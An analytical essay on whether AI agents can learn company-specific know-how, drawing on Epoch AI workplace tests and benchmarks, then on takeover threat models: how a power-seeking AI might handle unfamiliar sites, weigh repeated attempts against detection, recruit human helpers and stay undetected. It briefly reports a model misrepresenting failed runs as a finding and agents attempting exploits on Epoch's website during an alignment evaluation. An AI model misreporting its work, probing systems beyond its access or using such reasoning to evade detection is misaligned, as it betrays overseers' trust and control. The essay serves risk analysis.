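Patel and Mowshowitz disagree more about dates than about whether local learning matters. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI system could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn any office job as easily as a person. Mowshowitz was less pessimistic about both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds that the second would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up the research needed.

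### What Patel changed in August 2026

In August 2026, Patel still thought that written notes could not replace learning in the weights, at least if an AI was to do a whole job as well as a person. But he had changed his mind about competition. The previous December, he had expected that the first company to make progress on continual learning would not see runaway gains, because rivals would soon copy its method. Now he predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and the feedback from that work would improve it further.

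He also expected customers to become locked in. A programmer in 2026 could begin a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's. If agents retained what they learned from each customer, switching would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement from scratch.

This prediction is hard to reconcile with his December remark that an AI employee could read a company's messages and files in minutes. If reading them were enough to make an agent useful, a rival's agent could do the same, and switching would cost little. Lock-in on the scale he describes requires a lot of local skill that is not in the files, or a supplier that keeps what its agent has learned away from competitors. The prices that AI companies can charge established customers may therefore eventually give some evidence about the size of *s*.

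The August essay raises another difficulty for copying: thousands of slightly different models cost more to run than thousands of identical ones. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to produce each word, but one reading can serve many conversations at once if they share those weights. By Patel's rough calculation, a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to use its chips fully. A large firm with its own version could supply that many, but one person with a private version might use computing power more than a hundred times less efficiently.

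The penalty applies only if local learning changes all the weights. If what the model learns fits into a small set of extra weights or into the context, many customers can still share the main model, which helps keep the cost of local learning down.

### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on work from its own office, starting with researcher Anson Ho's job. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho proposed repeatedly testing how well AI does tasks that people do regularly. The agents failed all of his tasks, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

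Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch tried again in October 2026, with six models and 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Reviewers judged the work by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A person who submitted such work would have had to revise it or start again.

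Epoch published a further round on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect from a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

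Whether this supports Patel depends on why the models failed, and most of the reported faults have little to do with Epoch. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which any laboratory would have rejected. In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results.

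The clearest failure to match local practice was a chart that Fable 5.1 made for Epoch. Epoch had given the model many examples of its house style, but the chart was cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. This counts against Mowshowitz's suggestion of putting good examples in the context, though it is only one case. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding.

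A related weakness could slow local learning in every workplace. In the November round, models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that cannot see why a colleague's chart is better will learn little from it, no matter how many charts the company supplies.

The contractor result fits Patel's view a little better. Companies hire contractors for general skill and do not expect them to know much about the firm, so a model might match a contractor and lack only an employee's knowledge of the firm. But Epoch may simply demand more from its employees.

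To tell the two explanations apart, Epoch could give a model the same task with none of the company's documents and with all of them, then give the task and all the documents to an able person in their first week. If the documents raised the model's score a lot, the missing knowledge was local but written down. If the model and the newcomer both did badly with the documents, the missing knowledge was probably local and unwritten. If the newcomer did well with them and the model didn't, the model lacked general skill.

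### Following the rules of an unfamiliar office

Written guidance can help, as expert-written files did in the *SkillsBench* tests. But those files mostly explained how to do a kind of task, which is knowledge any firm could use, so the tests do not measure how much an agent gains from one company's private documents.

The ORGWorld benchmark comes closer to testing that. It puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

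That is a very large spread for models doing the same simulated jobs, so fitting into an unfamiliar organisation seems to be partly a general skill, like LocoFormer's ability to walk with an unfamiliar body. Once one model has this skill, developers can copy it to every instance. The rules are still specific to each organisation, but a better model needs less help to apply them. A simulation leaves out much of what makes real offices difficult, such as rules that staff no longer follow.

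Some work requires almost no knowledge of the employer, and agents have failed at that too. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. In an earlier round, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Nearly half of the failures were below a professional level, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed. That round included GPT-5, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so the score is weak evidence of what they can do. It does suggest that in 2025 a lack of general skill held agents back more than a lack of local knowledge.

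### Is the agent unable, or not allowed?

An agent can also fail at a job because nobody has given it the means to do it. For example, in Patel's test case of doing a small business's taxes, the agent has to search emails and orders, chase missing invoices, decide which expenses count, ask the owner about doubtful ones and submit the form.

An agent may fail to finish its owner's tax return for several reasons. If it misreads the tax rules, it lacks general skill, and one correction can reach every instance. If it doesn't know that the owner's trip to Boston was for an interview, it lacks local knowledge. If it can't open the owner's shopping account, it lacks access, and if the owner won't let it submit anything, it lacks permission. More training would fix neither of these last two problems. A simple test is to give a competent accountant the same logins and limits. If the accountant can't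 finish the return either, the agent's skill is not the obstacle.

The use of *forward-deployed engineers*, the best-known sign that models need local fitting, is open to the same confusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies employ these engineers to work with a customer's staff and make a model useful there. They connect it to the customer's software, write instructions and tests, and find out how the work is really done. An engineer who spends six weeks waiting for database access and two weeks explaining local procedures has spent eight weeks on one customer, but only the last two count towards *s*. The number of such engineers can also grow just because there are more customers.

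Companies have reason to withhold access even from very capable agents, because an agent that can find its way around an unfamiliar system may also be able to damage it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists an incident report about agents that attempted exploits on Epoch's website during an outside evaluation of AI alignment.

Pooling also depends on whether firms permit it. In his August essay, Patel expects many firms to resist letting AI companies train on their sessions. He thinks the AI companies may offer discounts to firms that agree, or withhold their best models from firms that refuse. He also warns that a user could plant a hidden malicious tendency in a model that learns from everyone. A firm might then be wary of receiving other customers' lessons as well as sharing its own. The pizza stores with different owners failed to share their lessons even without that worry.

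However, copying can spread trust. If one version of a model has prepared 3,000 tax returns without a serious error, the rule of three puts its error rate below about one in 1,000, and a new customer with similar taxes can rely on that record. An accountant's record is much harder to check. Mowshowitz recalls that a prestigious firm once left city tax off his return. Continual learning would weaken this advantage, because a version that had adapted to one customer would no longer be exactly the one that prepared the 3,000 returns.

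### How to tell whether the local part is shrinking

The most useful figure would be the time an agent needs at each new customer before its work passes without correction, excluding days spent waiting for access or approval. An AI company could record this for each customer and model release. If a new release needed less time than the last one at similar firms, the model would be getting better at learning a workplace. If the same release needed less time at its hundredth customer than at its tenth, the improvement would have to come from something other than the model, such as better skill files or engineers who had learned what to ask.

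Epoch's two rounds offer a little evidence on this from a single employer. Between October and November, Anthropic's leading score rose from 65% with Fable 5.1 to 82% with Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two rounds were equally hard, Anthropic's new release closed about half of the gap to 100% in a month, and OpenAI's brought no improvement. The scores measure quality rather than time, and they reflect both general skill and knowledge of Epoch.

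Epoch has also partly automated one step of its daily work, making basic charts. It dropped that task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. If the local part is shrinking, a firm should see one small task after another stop needing anyone to explain it, as happened here.

Time to useful work could still fail to show such progress, because customers give better agents harder jobs. An agent released in 2027 might take two weeks at a new firm to learn to run a department, when its 2026 predecessor took two weeks to learn to draw the department's charts. The company would have to keep some tasks the same across releases to see the difference.

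## Would an AI seeking power have to master every site?

A company that sells robotaxi rides or office agents has to satisfy customers at every site it serves. An AI trying to gain power could skip the places it handled badly and the tasks it could not learn. Missing local know-how would delay it only where its plans depended on that know-how. Pessimists about AI risk can suggest several ways an AI could get around such gaps, though they have not published all of them in this form.

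The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *The Problem* compares a *superintelligence*, an AI that far surpasses people at everything, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at least 10,000 times as fast as we do, and so do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that new technology would not arrive 10,000 times sooner, because it needs testing, just as a car that is 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times faster. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats it as an open question whether an AI that turned against humanity would win.

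### Can it afford to fail?

A robotaxi must almost never make a dangerous mistake, because one crash can end the whole service. MIRI argues that a superintelligence, by contrast, could prepare many ways of taking over at once and would need only one to work. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and failures had no consequences, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts would succeed.

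But failures might alert people. The essay *Limits to Learning* argues that nobody can do something unprecedented without first gathering data "by trying and conspicuously failing". Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and a probability *d* of alerting people, who then prevent any more attempts. Otherwise the AI simply tries again. The chance that it ever succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + *d*)

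If *p* and *d* are both 1%, the AI has an even chance of succeeding, however many attempts it is willing to make. Its chance falls to 17% if *d* is 5%, and to under 5% if *d* is 20%. So repeated attempts help an AI only if most of its failures go unnoticed.

Copies of one model would also tend to fail together, like the seven Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day. If 300 instances share a blind spot, their 300 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than a single attempt. Trying very different approaches would reduce this problem, but the AI would have to learn each approach separately.

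An AI that did not care about people could accept failures that no robotaxi company would. Injuring a bystander would matter to it only if people responded. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a scenario in which AI systems occasionally cause trouble but people keep using them because they are so profitable.

### Choosing sites or making them alike

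An AI could also work only at sites it already handled well, as Waymo did when it chose an easy part of the Phoenix area for its first public service. No prominent pessimist seems to have made this argument in answer to the site objection. In Karnofsky's scenario, a fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of AI systems. If almost any building would do, the AI could avoid the difficult ones. It would have less choice if it needed one of the few factories that can make the most advanced chips.

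An AI could also build uniform sites, as Intel did with its "Copy Exactly" factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for the institute Forethought, comes close to this argument but does not present it as an answer to site variation. It describes factories in which robots make more robots. Many of the first robots would probably be humanoid, because most existing equipment is designed for people. Later factories could use equipment designed for machines, which an AI could make the same everywhere.

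Someone would still have to build the first uniform factories, and even identical buildings would stand on different soils and use raw materials from different mines. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that a single robot probably could not copy itself. Copying it would take a whole set of factories, each making parts for the machines that make other parts.

The earlier algebra shows why this matters. If an AI needs *m* kinds of factory and builds *n* of each, the total effort is

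*m* × *T* + *m* × *n* × *s*

Uniform sites bring *s* close to zero but don't reduce *m* × *T*. If a self-sufficient robot industry needs 200 kinds of factory, the AI has to master 200 production processes before it can do without other suppliers. It could learn them all at the same time, but running 200 unfamiliar factories at once would be hard to hide.

The number of robots would also grow slowly at first. Davidson and Hadshar write that a company could run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it had trained one, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots. The number of robots in the world took six years to complete its most recent doubling. With plentiful AI labour and today's physical technology, they tentatively estimate that the first doubling would take about a year.

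Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or ten years at that pace. Robots would become cheaper to make as manufacturers gained experience. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, in line with one of the learning rates Davidson and Hadshar consider, the ten doublings would take about five and a half years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources might impose.

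MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid some of this delay by using very small machines, which could build things and run experiments much faster than human-sized ones. That would shorten each round of learning, but the AI would first have to develop the machines.

### Using people who already know the site

An AI does not have to learn a site if it can use people who already know it. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy, because they will profit from it. He also thinks AI systems could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them.

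There would be enough AI managers to direct these people. Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The calculation assumes that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much human labour directed by AI could produce before robots take over the work. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them. They allow for output to double as workers become more productive, triple as organisations are better run, and double again as office workers move to manual jobs. They round the total to about ten times today's physical output.

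The tripling is the least certain of these figures because it assumes that an AI could close the whole gap between top firms and average ones, and part of that gap comes from measurement error or location. If better organisation raised output by only 50%, the total gain would still be sixfold, so an AI could gain a great deal from human workers without replacing their local knowledge.

Optimists can answer that these workers could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that if AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. The same reasoning applies to factories and power stations, where people can stop work as long as the site depends on their know-how. Kokotajlo said on a podcast with Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans. In that situation, workers' ability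 to refuse would no longer offer any protection.

Workers might also notice that something was wrong and report it. If each of 300 helpers independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 95%. Making 300 attempts would therefore raise an AI's chance of being reported as well as its chance of succeeding at least once.

But many helpers might see nothing unusual. A technician can repair a data centre's cooling system without learning what its computers are calculating. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless isolated attacks and wait for a chance to act together. He expects some warning signs, but not necessarily enough time to act on them.

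Even *Limits to Learning*, which rejects the idea of a sudden takeover, describes a slower danger of this kind. Many AI agents could run part of the economy and share what they learned. If people gradually lost the ability to manage without them, shutting the agents down would become very disruptive. The workers could still refuse in theory, but they might have no practical alternative.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about such controls. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems. They think AI's benefits and risks both come from its deployment, which gives people many chances to intervene. Keeping people in charge of sites that only they understand is one way to preserve those chances, though companies would have to accept the cost.

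### Working only in software

Karnofsky's scenario starts with an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Davidson and Hadshar expect this remote work to be easier to automate, partly because it avoids "tricky real-world frictions". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines millions of instances working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. They control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, though he adds that the response time of the physical world might slow them down.

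When the site is software, an AI can copy the site as well as the skill. It can install a thousand copies of a common spreadsheet program and practise in all of them, and what it learns will work in every other copy. It can't practise this way in a city or a drug plant, because nobody can make a thousand exact copies of one.

This advantage is smaller for private systems, since an outsider usually cannot copy a company's records or see its unwritten rules. It is smaller still for work like trading or negotiating, where other people respond to what the AI does. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra asks in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* how well training on games and simulations carries over to making money, surviving in the wild or avoiding shutdown. She says good tests are scarce because outsiders do not know what a model has trained on.

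Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, through the kind of feedback loop he sees in self-driving. If he is right, an AI confined to software would learn little about running a factory until someone gave it access to one. Karnofsky would reply that many companies will be eager to give it that access.

### Undertakings that happen only once

Pooling experience helps least with things that happen only once. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* was optimistic about how fast AI could learn, but made an exception for war. The reader imagined a large group of AI copies noticing that they lacked a skill, building environments to practise it in and updating the shared model. But copies cannot practise on a thousand wars, and taking over the world would be at least as hard to rehearse.

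*Limits to Learning* makes a similar argument from AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook centuries of human experience at Go in days by playing against itself. No such unlimited practice exists for unprecedented tasks in the real world. Even the Moon landings, which look like success at the first attempt, depended on earlier failures. The astronauts trained in simulators and experimental vehicles, and the engineers had enough money to keep failing until they understood rockets. By contrast, some Arctic explorers starved because they did not know how the local Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters.

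MIRI answers that a very fast thinker would prepare for every test as carefully as engineers prepare a space probe. Those engineers can't test a dozen designs a day, so they plan thoroughly and run cheap simulations to reduce the number of expensive tests. The Moon landings also partly support MIRI's view, since the engineers did most of their learning before the first landing.

A simulation can mislead its user if it leaves something out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a study that gave AI agents physics simulators with hidden faults, such as omitting heat lost through the sides of a sample. When a simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings. They measured where the simulator was accurate and relied on it only there.

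This is good evidence that strong models can avoid trusting a bad simulation. But the agents could check the simulation against real measurements, which don't exist for a war that hasn't begun. They were also studying a sample rather than facing an enemy who would try to surprise them.

An AI could still practise many parts of a unique undertaking. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that copies have practised until each works 99% of the time. All 20 will succeed about 82% of the time. If the plan also has one step that nobody can rehearse, and that step has a 50% chance of working, the plan's chance of success falls to about 41%. More copies could perfect the 20 practised steps, but would not improve the unrehearsed one unless it resembled something they had done before.

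People would be at a similar disadvantage, since nobody has practised stopping an AI takeover. MIRI argues that developers would have to give a superintelligence the right goals on their first critical try, because an early mistake could be fatal. An AI that could choose when to act would also have more time to prepare than the people responding to it.

### Which tasks gain most from copying?

Tolerable failure, quick feedback and similar sites, which make fast adaptation possible, also affect how much an AI gains from copying.

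| Task | Is failure tolerable? | Is feedback quick? | Are sites alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a common computer program | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Running identical factories | Usually, at a cost | For most faults | Mostly |
| Directing workers in existing factories | Usually, if nobody is hurt | Often | Partly |
| Driving in a new city | Often not | Yes, except for rare dangers | Mostly |
| Moving a drug process to another plant | Only at small scale | No | Often not |
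| Winning a war | Rarely | Often not | No |

Copying helps most in ordinary software work, where one instance can make mistakes without doing much harm and every other instance can use the lesson at once. It helps least in war, where mistakes may be irreversible and the next conflict will be different.

An AI can often work around a single unfavourable condition. If it cannot tolerate failure but the sites are alike, it can practise on a spare site or in an accurate simulation. If the sites differ but feedback is quick and failures do little harm, it can learn each site on arrival, as the walking robots learned to use unfamiliar bodies. If the only problem is slow feedback, it can try different things at a thousand similar sites at the same time and wait for the results together.

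A site is much harder to master when it combines several difficulties. If a site is unlike any other and the AI must not fail there, it has nowhere safe to practise. Slow feedback makes this worse, because the AI may build the rest of its plan on a mistake before discovering it.

These difficulties would protect people only if every route to power included at least one such task. Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to an AI takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure, which would take time to build. Karnofsky's scenario might need much less construction, because people may already have given AI systems control of many robots and weapons.
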